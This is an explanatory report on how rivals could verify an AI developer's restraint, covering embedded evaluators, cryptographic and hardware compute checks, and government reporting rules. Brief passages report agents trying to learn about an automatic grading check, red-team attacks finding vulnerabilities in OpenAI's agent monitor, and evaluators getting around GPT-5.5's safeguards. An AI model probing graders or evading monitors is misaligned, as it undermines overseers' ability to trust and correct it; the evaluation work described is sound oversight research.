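Other evaluators get less access than METR. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* reports that SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, carries out narrow reviews for Anthropic and needs its permission to publish them, while a middle tier of evaluators receives more information and can publish without permission.

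Altman had promised evaluators "employee-like access" at OpenAI too. On 16 November, the company named four organizations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. Apollo Research will study whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. Goodfire will analyze models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Transluce will review the company's alignment tests, and METR will assess alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest RL run. METR's task is the most useful for checking restraint because OpenAI's main pause in August concerned such a run.

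Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out its terms in detail, and they are much tighter than METR's at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Announced on 15 October | Six weeks from early December |
| Staff | Six people | People whom OpenAI has approved |
| Access | Similar to Anthropic's own risk teams | A handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts; OpenAI decides on any further requests |
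| Payment | None | None, though OpenAI covers computing costs and provides workspace |
| Publication | Redactions only in narrow categories | OpenAI may request redactions of any non-public information; no results on internal-only models |

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the restriction that matters most to rivals. If Transluce found an unreleased model far more capable than anything on sale, it could tell the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which receives the unredacted report, but not Anthropic or the Chinese government.

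Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedding evaluators exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the program doesn't meet Altman's pledge. He also points out that OpenAI presented the program as fulfilling the White House accord, without mentioning the pledge.

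The accord is a much easier promise to keep. Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI signed the voluntary one-page document with President Trump on 29 September. It includes a commitment to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess safety practices, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. CNBC notes that nobody had settled how to fund evaluators, how much access to give them or who they should report to. A company could probably satisfy the clause by hiring a firm to review its safety procedures, but a rival would learn nothing from that about the company's pace.

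Transluce's six weeks at OpenAI were just beginning in early December. METR's stay at Anthropic had ended before November, according to Tech Trenches, so METR was not there to check that Anthropic had postponed the training run planned for that month. A short return visit to read the clusters' job records would have been far more informative than another paragraph in the prospectus. But the developer decides when evaluators come and whether they return, and it can end the arrangement by letting the agreement lapse. OpenAI and Transluce, for example, intend to carry out a fuller assessment in early 2027 but haven't finalized the details.

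### What evaluators have published so far

Most of the independent evaluators' published work is about safety. After the attack on Hugging Face, two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI studying roughly 1,300 transcripts of its agents' actions. MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) reports that the three took no payment, agreed in advance to answer seven questions, and gave OpenAI the right to redact. They stated that nothing important to their conclusions had been cut. They found that the agents were trying to learn about an automatic grading check that OpenAI never ran. The study is valuable, but it did not cover how fast OpenAI was building its next model.

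A smaller team then spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents and found several new vulnerabilities, according to METR's list of reports. One METR employee had done the same at Anthropic in March. A rival can infer from this work that METR is competent and publishes unflattering results.

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are more relevant to the question of pace. In February Anthropic argued that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) agreed in May but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. The staff survey behind it was small, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic had also overlooked the possibility of AI greatly speeding up AI research well before automating all of it. METR published this criticism while relying on Anthropic for access, which is better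 evidence of independence than a written policy on conflicts of interest.

Anthropic's report also relied on evidence that the public can't see, including internal monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR had seen some of this evidence through other work with the company, but it acknowledges in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that it did not examine whether Anthropic was right to leave the evidence out of the report.

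On 5 November METR published its finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. So an evaluator with good access can report on a developer's pace, even when the result makes the company look less restrained. The finding may have been more welcome to investors, who began trading Anthropic's shares two weeks later. But METR measured how fast the company had been moving, and nobody has yet published an embedded evaluator's check of a promised slowdown.

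Developers have had more control over some other reports. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, any participating company could withdraw partway through for any reason. METR mentioned redactions only when it thought they were highly relevant to its conclusions, and it admits that some interesting supporting details were removed without a note. Readers of that report therefore have to trust METR's judgment about the omitted material as well as the published material.

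### OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers

Around the beginning of October, OpenAI dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who worked on safety and alignment. Keach Hagey, Maxwell Zeff and Berber Jin first reported the story in The Wall Street Journal, citing people familiar with the matter who said the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organization. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes that report and OpenAI's first statement.

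Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. He wrote that managers told him he was losing his job because of how he had communicated with METR, but that they gave no details and put nothing in writing. He added that "talking to METR was my job," as quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organizations, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Balesni denies ever sharing the company's intellectual property.

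OpenAI responded on 9 October in a statement printed in full in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The company said that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and a breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described in their open letter. It denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns. It declined to give details because it generally keeps employment matters private.

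Outsiders can't tell who is right because OpenAI hasn't published its evidence. Korbak and Balesni also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. So far it hasn't. METR published its attack on OpenAI's monitoring on 22 October and is one of the four assessors.

Embedding may be damaged even if OpenAI's account is entirely true. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that someone would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. Evaluators depend on what such people tell them. In its October 2025 review of Anthropic, METR used interviews with key employees as evidence, alongside documents and written answers. Interviews matter even more for checking restraint, because an engineer may mention using a cluster that appears in no company record. Apollo's terms at OpenAI make such a conversation less likely. NPR reports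 that if an employee who isn't on a preapproved list contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors have to bring OpenAI in before discussing anything of substance.

### Relying on an evaluator that the developer chose

In the earlier example, an audit that cut a racing developer's chance of publishing the same figures from 0.6 to 0.1 raised a rival's belief in restraint from 30% to 79%. Suppose the rival now thinks there is a one-in-four chance that the evaluator would go along with a deception. A racing developer's chance of success becomes

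0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.225,

and the rival's belief rises only to about 63%. If it thinks the chance is three in four, its belief reaches just 45%, not much better than the 39% it would have with no audit at all.

Money is the most familiar reason for doubt. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) write that empirical work on financial auditing shows that dependence on a client systematically biases findings in management's favor. Their example is Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing it, and ignored signs of fraud. One scandal doesn't show how common the problem is, but Accenture's position at Anthropic is uncomfortably similar to Arthur Andersen's at Enron. Last December, Anthropic (2025) announced a partnership in which about 30,000 Accenture professionals are to be trained on Claude,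 and the two companies formed a joint business group to sell it. Accenture would therefore have a lot to lose from an unfavorable report even if somebody else paid for the evaluation.

METR takes no payment from AI companies, and it raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, CNBC reports. It still depends on the companies for access to unreleased models and free use of their products, and it admits this gives it an incentive to stay on cordial terms with them. Some of its staff also have close personal relationships with people at AI companies. METR disclosed these ties itself, but a skeptical rival could still reasonably hold them against it.

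Evaluators are also short of people and time. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff. SecureBio had four business days to test GPT-6 Astra before its release, although at least 20 are often necessary, according to an industry standard. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and will inevitably leave things unreviewed. He is probably right about a full audit, but checking that one large training run hasn't started is a far smaller job, and six people with the cluster logs could plausibly do it.

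### Remedies, and which rivals they would satisfy

Koivula and Tlaie want AI companies to pay into a common fund, perhaps 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million for each leading company. The fund would choose and pay the assessors, and assessors who worked with a single company would have to rotate. Anthropic also says assessors' pay should eventually come from pooled or government sources. Such a fund would stop fees from biasing assessors, but it would also have to bar them from selling other services to the companies, or Accenture's conflict would remain.

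Using several evaluators helps if their weaknesses are unrelated. If one honest evaluator is enough to expose the deception in the example above, adding a second with an independent one-in-four chance of going along with it would raise the rival's belief from 63% to about 75%. The gain is smaller if the two evaluators share donors and friends, as they easily might in a field of a few dozen organizations.

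Requiring evaluators to publish their disagreements with the developer would address subtler forms of pressure. METR is already allowed to comment on Anthropic's redactions, and Transluce has promised to report which requests for access OpenAI declined and how that affected Transluce's conclusions. But an evaluator that hopes to be invited back has a reason not to voice disagreements unless it is required to. To make a pause credible, the contract could require the evaluator to state on fixed dates whether it can still confirm the pause, and to announce publicly if the developer ends its access early.

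Such terms might well satisfy a domestic competitor. OpenAI and Anthropic both already let METR in, so each knows how carefully METR works and could make its own slowdown conditional on METR confirming the other's. Government licensing of evaluators might add some confidence. California has passed a law setting up a framework for independent verification organizations, and a bill in Congress would do something similar nationally. Andrew Freedman, whose nonprofit Fathom promotes the idea, thinks that without government oversight, evaluators could start approving whatever keeps their clients happy.

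A license from the US government would do little to reassure the Chinese government. Chinese officials would see an American nonprofit, with friends at American companies, vouching for American restraint, and they couldn't inspect what the nonprofit had redacted. Even a close ally's access can be too limited. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute found a way around the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 but couldn't properly test whether the final version had fixed the problem. A foreign government would at least want a say in who the evaluators are, perhaps by picking them from a third country it trusts. It might insist on sending its own inspectors, and it would need them at every leading American company.

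## Technical proof of what a cluster has been computing

A rival that relies on an embedded evaluator has to trust someone the developer let in. Machine-produced records could reduce that dependence. A competitor or a foreign government could run tests that would probably expose false records, instead of taking METR's word that a postponed run hasn't begun.

### Hash commitments

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, called the file's hash. Changing one comma in the file changes the whole hash. Nobody knows a practical way to find a second file with the same hash, or to work back from the hash to the file.

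Suppose the developer with 100,000 H100-equivalents logs every job it runs in December and publishes the log's hash on 1 January. Competitors learn nothing about the jobs from the hash. In March an auditor receives the log, calculates its hash and compares it with the published one. If they match, the developer has not changed the log since 1 January, though the log may already have been false then.

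The developer should add a long random number to the file before hashing it. Otherwise a competitor could guess a short entry such as "no pretraining", hash the guess, and see whether the hashes matched. The developer can also hash each job separately, then hash the results together in pairs until only one hash remains. Publishing that hash commits the developer to the whole log, and the developer can later reveal a single job for checking while keeping the rest secret.

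A commitment could have helped with Anthropic's postponed run, where one complaint was that nobody outside the company had seen the original November date. If Anthropic had published a hash of its training schedule in September, it could have revealed the schedule in November and shown that it had included the date since September. A racing developer could still commit to a schedule it never meant to keep, or commit to several and reveal the most convenient one. Rivals should therefore accept only one schedule per quarter, and give it more weight if it names the chips reserved for the run.

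### Recomputing a random sample

Someone still has to compare the log with what the chips did, most directly by repeating some of the work. For each job, the log records the program, the model's weights, the inputs and the claimed outputs. A checker picks jobs at random, runs them again on her own chips, and sees whether the outputs match. She needs the weights and perhaps customers' messages to do this, so the developer has to trust her or the sealed facility where she works.

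If a share *f* of the declared work is false and the checker recomputes *n* independent random samples of it, her chance of catching at least one false sample is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*.

If a developer misreports 1% of its records, 300 random checks will catch it with probability 1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%. This probability doesn't depend on the size of the cluster, so 300 checks work as well for a million chips as for a thousand. But 1% of a very large cluster is still enough for a large secret run. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* that 3,200 checks would have a 96% chance of catching a developer that misreported 0.1% of its records.

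These odds are good enough against what cryptographers call a covert adversary, which cheats only if it expects to get away with it. But they depend on assumptions that such a developer would try to break. The checker must choose her samples after the developer has committed to the log, and the developer must be unable to predict her choice. Every check of false work must also expose it. If only half do, the chance of catching the developer in 300 checks falls from 95% to 78%.

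Jobs also differ in size, so the checker should sample chip-hours instead of jobs. A secret training run might be one job among 100,000, and a random sample of 300 jobs would include it only 0.3% of the time. If she samples chip-hours, a run that used 1% of the cluster's time has a 1% chance of turning up in each draw. Recomputation can't reveal work missing from the log, such as training on chips that the developer lists as idle, so she also needs other evidence that the log is complete.

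Honest mistakes cause the opposite problem. If one honest job in 10,000 fails to match because of a hardware fault or a software bug, 300 checks have about a 3% chance of producing at least one false alarm, and 30,000 checks have about a 95% chance. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft of a complete verification system for rival states, warns that an agreement would soon collapse if the checker treated every bug as a violation. But if the checker accepted every excuse, cheating would carry little risk. The draft recommends that both sides agree in advance on a procedure for investigating mismatches, but does not yet specify one.

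### Getting the same answer twice

Recomputation is difficult because AI chips round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. The order depends on the type of chip, the software version, and the batch size (how many requests the chip processes together). Auditors have therefore had to accept approximate matches, which gives a cheating developer some room to hide false work.

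Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, wrote software in 2025 that gives the same output at every batch size, but it reduced throughput by about 20%. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, argues that developers mostly don't need such software. On several kinds of Nvidia chip running two widely used inference programs, repeated runs gave bit-for-bit identical outputs as long as the chip type, software, number format, batch size and division of the model across chips stayed the same. Only batch size changes often while a model is in service, so the developer would have to log one extra whole number each time it ran the model on a batch.

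The exceptions were a few routines for compressed models, in which the order of addition is unpredictable. Cankaya also built an emulator that predicts the exact output of four types of Nvidia chip on an ordinary processor, so a checker doesn't need the same chips as the developer. The largest full test used a model with only 4 billion parameters, but the result is encouraging because a developer could no longer blame rounding for a false output if checkers expected an exact match.

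Training is harder to repeat exactly than inference. *OVIG* (2026) describes exact replay as difficult to deploy in training systems that developers have optimized for speed. Its method compares gradients, the adjustments that a training step calculates for the weights, and tolerates the differences that honest replay on other hardware produces. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) proposes something similar for customers who pay a company to fine-tune a model. The company hashes its records of the work in blocks, and the customer recomputes chosen blocks and accepts small numerical differences. A cheating developer could exploit the tolerance in either method, so a check on training is probably less reliable than a check on inference.

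### Reconstructing a training run

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed a way for governments to check that nobody had carried out a forbidden large training run. At random moments, firmware (software built into the chip) would copy the piece of the model's weights the chip was holding and store a hash of it where the owner couldn't alter it. The developer would keep a *training transcript* of the training data, the settings, and copies of the weights saved along the way.

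Inspectors would then choose chips at random, confirm their serial numbers, check for tampering and read the stored hashes of model weights. For each hash, the developer would have to produce a training transcript that leads to the matching weights. The data and settings almost completely determine the weights, so it should be very hard to invent a false transcript that produces the same ones. A true transcript would show how much compute the run used. It might also show whether the run was new or continued an old one, which published totals can leave out.

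Shavit calculates how many chips inspectors would need to check for a 90% chance of catching a violation within 30 days of its end, if each chip stores a hash every ten days on average. For an owner of 100,000 H100s and a limit of 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP, checking about 60 chips a year would be enough to catch a run of at least twice the limit. If the limit were about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, the size of GPT-3's training run, the number would rise to 24,300. Larger fleets also require more checks. For an owner with as much capacity as OpenAI had at the end of 2025, inspectors would need to check roughly 1,000 chips a year under the larger limit.

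The checker has to trust the firmware, and therefore the chipmaker that signs it. She also has to trust the tests for false transcripts, which Shavit presents as an open problem. The firmware can't easily tell AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modeling, so some chips would have to be exempt. Many chips already in use lack the necessary security features.

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) covers the transcript tests, which need no new hardware. The developer fixes the order of its data and the random numbers that set the starting weights, and saves the weights at regular intervals. The checker can retrain the model from one saved copy to the next and see whether she gets nearly the same weights. Retraining takes a lot of compute, so she does it only for a few suspicious segments.

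For the other segments she uses a test that takes less compute. A model predicts text unusually well just after training on it, and the advantage fades as training continues. If a saved copy shows no such advantage on the data that supposedly came just before it, the developer has probably invented that part of the transcript. In experiments on small language models, these methods detected a wide range of attacks, using as little as 1.3% of the original training compute.

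Choi and colleagues don't claim that their tests are provably robust, and they expect the tests to miss a transcript that is false in only a few data points. The checker also has to see the data, code and weights. Few developers would show these to an outsider, and METR's agreement with Anthropic excludes details of model architecture. A successful test would confirm the compute total for one declared model, but not that the developer had trained no others. Shavit's random inspection of chips is meant to check for those.

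### Signed hardware reports and zero-knowledge proofs

Confidential computing might let a developer prove facts about a computing job without revealing its weights or data. The chip runs the job in a protected mode that even the chip's owner can't inspect, then uses a secret key to sign a statement identifying the program it loaded. Suppose both sides have approved a program that calculates a run's total compute and reports only whether it exceeds a limit. The checker would then see the signed statement and a yes or no.

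She has to trust that the chipmaker built no back door and that nobody has copied the key or broken into the chip. Nvidia already sells chips with confidential computing, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates it as needing more research before governments could rely on it to oversee AI chips. It reports that current versions did not support jobs spread over several GPUs, while frontier training uses thousands. A signed report on one job also leaves the rest of the cluster unaccounted for, so a developer that wanted to prove a pause would need reports covering nearly all of its chip-hours.

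*Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees*, or flexHEGs, would add separate security hardware instead of relying on the AI chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a design in which a second chip, called a guarantee processor, sits between the AI chip and everything else, inside a tamper-proof enclosure. The processor monitors all data and instructions passing in and out, and signs claims about what the AI chip did. Any attempt to open the enclosure triggers erasure of the signing key, and could also trigger destruction of the AI chip. The processor could also enforce rules, for example by blocking forbidden jobs.

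Two hostile governments might not trust each other's guarantee processors. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) suggests passing everything through two processors, one from each side, and locking the device if their outputs differ. Each side could also build its own enclosure, one inside the other. In the paper's illustrative figures, this duplication raises the security hardware's share of the cost from 5% to 10%. The paper also proposes testing a random sample of finished devices. If an attacker slipped 1,000 compromised devices into production and inspectors tested one device in every thousand, the inspectors would have a 63% chance of finding at least one compromised device.

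A zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics instead of special hardware. The developer commits to a model's weights with a hash, then produces a proof that a given output came from that model. Anyone can check the proof without learning the weights. Producing these proofs takes an enormous amount of compute. In 2023, Choi and colleagues dismissed cryptographic proofs of whole training runs as impractically slow. Proofs may be more practical for a sample of inference. Suppose a proof takes a million times as much compute as the original work. If the checker demanded proofs for one token in every billion, the developer would need only 0.1% more compute. A developer that falsified three billion tokens would still have a 95% chance of getting caught. The extra compute could be thousands of times greater, though, if the proof for a token had to cover all the earlier tokens in a long conversation.

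### Watching the traffic

In ordinary training, thousands of chips constantly exchange updates to the weights, whereas inference mostly involves sending short pieces of text in and out. A checker may therefore be able to tell what a cluster is doing from its network traffic, without looking inside any chip.

Cankaya and colleagues designed a device for the cables that connect a data center to the outside world. It hashes everything that passes through and sends only the hashes to the checker, while the developer keeps the data. Later the checker picks some hashes at random, and the developer sends the matching data to a secure facility. The facility recomputes the outputs from the inputs and reports whether they match the originals. An output that it can't reproduce might contain the results of secret work.

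Neither side has to trust a chip made by the other. A passive splitter gives the developer a copy of whatever the device sends to the checker, so the developer can confirm that it contains only hashes. Both sides can inspect the splitter, which is little more than fused glass fiber. They still need guards, cameras or sensors to ensure that no other cable or radio link leaves the building. The device makes it hard to get a secretly trained model out of the data center, but it doesn't prevent the training. A developer that planned to release the model a few months later might accept the delay.

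Scher and Thiergart favor limiting the traffic as well as monitoring it. They suggest dividing a data center into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and very slow ones between groups. Suppose each group can send 10 megabytes a second. A streamed token takes about 200 bytes with its packaging, so the link could carry about 50,000 tokens a second to customers. But a full set of updates for a model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, would take

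10^12 ÷ 10^7 = 100,000 seconds ≈ 28 hours.

Limiters that restrict communication between groups of chips would make a large training run across many groups very slow, because ordinary training shares updates after every step, which typically takes seconds. The checker would need to trust the limiters and the building's security, but wouldn't see any code, weights or customer data. The method is weakened as researchers keep finding ways to train with less communication. It also suits reinforcement learning poorly, because much of that work is inference.

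Power use is another possible clue. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) looks for the rhythm of training in a facility's electricity demand, which drops by about 30% roughly once a second, each time the chips stop computing to exchange updates. The method has been tested only on simulated data, and the simulation's model of inference is less well supported than its model of training. An operator could smooth out the rhythm with stored energy. Even a clear signal wouldn't show how large the training run was, so a permitted fine-tuning job could look much like a forbidden pretraining run.

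### How close the methods are to use

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 experts and identified six largely independent ways to verify how a country uses AI chips. Three are technical: security features in the chips, network taps, and sensors such as power meters. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence agencies. The researchers found plausible solutions to every technical problem they identified, but they expect that cheaters could get around the technical methods until research has advanced substantially. The methods that rely on people could provide some assurance with little preparation.

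Scher and Thiergart reached a similar conclusion in 2024. They judged that most of the methods they studied needed years of research, but that physical access to data centers could often replace missing technology. They were more optimistic about one flexHEG design, and thought engineers could develop and test it in less than two years and then add it to existing chips. Two years later, there is little public sign of a finished device.

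*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* aims for a much faster schedule by not requiring chips that both sides trust. According to the draft, nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that rivals could both trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple devices. The proposed system therefore uses ordinary components, and each side checks the other's results. The goal is for operators to be able to install it within weeks or months, for less than 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware and ideally less than 1%. Nobody has yet shown that these targets are achievable. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration version of their network device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, but a demonstration would fall far short of a system that could protect 100,000 chips against a hostile government.

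*AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes two of the pilots that began in 2026. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is testing network taps and recomputation on one rack of Nvidia H200s. Lucid Computing, a startup, has fitted monitoring equipment to H100 servers for a government-funded team to attack. That team controls the test plan and publishes its findings even when a method fails, which makes Lucid's results more credible than a company's report on its own product.

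The field is still small. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that just over 100 researchers and engineers attended a meeting in May on confidential computing, zero-knowledge proofs, recomputation and similar methods.

### The dispute over Plan A

Plan A, AI Futures Project's proposal for slowing AI development, relies on measures that operators could add to existing data centers. Operators would disconnect the fast network between racks, limit the remaining links, and recompute a sample of the traffic. They would also periodically erase each rack's memory so that a secretly trained model couldn't build up there.

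Assessments disagree about how much these measures would slow secret training. The more optimistic view is that recomputing a small sample of work could make such training a thousand times slower, with little effect on inference. The skeptical view is that current prototypes would barely slow RL, which needs much less communication than pretraining. On that view, at least one measure has to become far stricter. The checker could account for more than 95% of the cluster's computation, operators could erase the cluster's memory every few minutes, or recomputation could leave less than 0.01% of the traffic unexplained, compared with about 1% for the prototypes in the skeptical assessment.

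Part of this disagreement may be resolved soon. If Cankaya's exact matches hold up on frontier models, much less than 1% of inference traffic would remain unexplained. Even some skeptics now think engineers could prototype the stricter measures within months. Erasing memory looks harder. In an early test by Amodo, erasing one rack took about 24 hours and apparently left more than 100 terabytes untouched, enough space for a hundred trillion-parameter models at one byte per parameter.

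Recomputation confirms which program ran, but not whether that program was training a model. One solution is to allow only programs and weights that both sides have approved. This might work for a data center that only serves customers, but it would not suit a developer's research clusters well, because staff and AI agents write new programs there every day.

### What one developer could adopt alone

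| Method | Possible with today's chips? | Whose help the developer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Hash commitments to logs and schedules | Yes | Nobody's, until someone checks them |
| Proof of training data | Yes, though tested only on small models | A checker whom it trusts with data and weights |
| Recomputing a sample of inference | Yes, at pilot scale | A checker with a secure facility |
| Signed reports from confidential computing | Only for small jobs | Chipmakers, for large training runs |
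| Network taps and bandwidth limiters | Yes, with new equipment | The data center's owner, and a rival's engineers to inspect the equipment |
| Weight snapshots | No, in most cases | Chipmakers, to write and sign the firmware |
| FlexHEGs | Perhaps, as an addition to existing chips | Hardware makers, and a rival's engineers to build or approve the design |

A developer that rents its chips needs more help than one that owns them. Anthropic, for example, couldn't install network taps in Google's or Amazon's data centers without their consent. On the other hand, if either company operated the taps itself, one of the rivals Anthropic needs to convince would be collecting the evidence.

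A developer could start with hash commitments, publishing a hash of its job logs every day from now on at almost no cost. On its own this would be weak evidence of restraint, because a racing developer could just as easily publish hashes of false logs. But the racing developer would have to invent a consistent account now, without knowing how good the checks will be in two years. If a developer saved the underlying data, a later checker could test today's claims with better tools. If it refused to produce the data, rivals would have good reason to assume it had been racing.

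For a domestic competitor, the next step could be a small pilot in which METR or another evaluator recomputes a sample of inference from one cluster. The competitor wouldn't need to inspect the equipment if it trusted the evaluator. The Chinese government would probably want its own engineers to inspect the taps and build half of the checking hardware. No American company could agree to that without the US government's approval.

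A perfect record of what one cluster computed could show that no large training run took place there between November and January, or that the chips were used only to serve customers, but it couldn't settle which experiments counted as capabilities research.

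## Reporting large training runs to governments

A developer could also report its training runs to a government. This needs no new equipment, because legal penalties make the report credible. Whoever signs a false report risks a fine or even prison, so claiming restraint is riskier for a developer that is racing than for one that is holding back. But a report can't reassure rivals unless they know what it contains, and current laws either keep training figures confidential or don't require developers to report them.

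### The American rule that never took effect

A US rule proposed in 2024 would have produced the most useful reports for checking restraint. It grew out of Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. The order covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if they learned mainly from biological sequences, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Biden AI executive order says companies will have to report large compute*. It also required anyone with a large computing cluster to report its location and computing power. In January 2024 the government used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets it demand information from industry, to privately collect information on frontier development, according to the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank.

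That September the Commerce Department proposed a permanent version. Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* describes quarterly reports that would cover training runs above 10^26 operations and clusters capable of at least 10^20 operations a second, including plans for the next six months. About 100,000 H100s, the size of the imaginary cluster in earlier sections, would reach the cluster threshold and take about 29 days to do 10^26 FLOP at 40% utilization. Companies would also have had to answer the department's follow-up questions and, if they had nothing to report, affirm this every quarter, according to AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024).

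The six-month plans would have helped document the postponement of Anthropic's run. If Anthropic had settled on November by the summer, its July report would have given that date, and a later report would have given January. The government would then have had a dated record of the original plan, which critics of the announcement said was missing. The quarterly affirmation would have come even closer to a declaration of restraint, because a company would have formally stated that it had no large run to report.

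Rivals would not have seen these reports. The Defense Production Act bars officials from publishing what companies submit in confidence, unless the president decides that secrecy would harm national defense. In any case, President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the Commerce Department never finalized the rule.

### What the laws now require

The EU's AI Act requires a developer that sells a general-purpose model in the EU to notify the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, if the model's training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The developer must do this within two weeks of knowing that the model will pass the threshold. It can know this well before training ends, because developers reserve their chips in advance. It must also keep technical documentation that states the compute used and the training time, and give it to the AI Office on request. These duties apply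 wherever the developer is based (Mondaq, *EU AI Act Obligations For GPAI Models Now Applicable*).

California's SB 53 uses compute only to determine which developers it covers. Developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have over $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework and summaries of their risk assessments. Every three months, they must also send the state's emergency services office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their models. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar requirements. Neither law requires developers to state how much compute they used, though publishing the documents required for a frontier model reveals that the model passed 10^26 operations.

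China has no compute threshold. A company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China before offering a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. The assessment covers training data and the model's answers to sensitive questions. The administration publishes the names of registered services, so outsiders can tell when a model reaches the public, but not when training began. Companies don't have to register models they use only in their own research.

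| Rules | What triggers a report | Is a compute figure required? | Who receives it | Maximum penalty for a false report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US proposal of 2024 (never final) | A training run above 10^26 FLOP, or a very large cluster | Yes, with plans for six months | Commerce Department | Prison, under the general law on false statements |
| EU AI Act | A model above 10^25 FLOP for the EU market | Yes | AI Office | €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher |
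| California's SB 53 | A model above 10^26 FLOP | No | The public and the state emergency office | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | A model above 10^26 FLOP | No | The public and a new state office | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| China's generative AI rules | A service for the Chinese public | No | Cyberspace Administration | Loss of registration and a fine of 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) |

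The laws also differ in which compute they count. The imaginary model in the section on compute totals used 4 × 10^26 FLOP for pretraining (including last year's) and post-training, and another 0.5 × 10^26 to generate its training data. California counts the original training run and later modifications such as reinforcement learning, for a total of 4 × 10^26. The EU also counts synthetic data generation, which brings the total to 4.5 × 10^26. Both definitions prevent a developer from hiding a large run by splitting it in two, but both probably leave out the 5.5 × 10^26 used for experiments and abandoned runs.

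### What a false report costs

In an earlier example, a developer had $5 billion to gain from racing in secret and even odds of getting caught, so only a penalty above $10 billion would deter it. California's $1 million penalty is trivial by comparison. It also applies only to false statements about catastrophic risk or about whether the developer follows its published framework, so it might not cover a false compute total. This is a good reason to move compute reports from SB 53 frameworks to financial disclosures, as Dean and Larsen want.

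The EU's fines are much larger but might still be too small. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue could pay up to $1.5 billion. Losing the European market could cost it much more, and the EU can cut off companies that break the rules, according to AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026). Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam likewise argues in Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) that an order to stop using a system could hurt more than a fine.

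Criminal penalties may deter false reports better than fines. Anyone who knowingly makes a materially false statement to a US federal agency can go to prison for up to five years. The person who signs the report would receive only a small part of the company's $5 billion but would personally serve any prison sentence.

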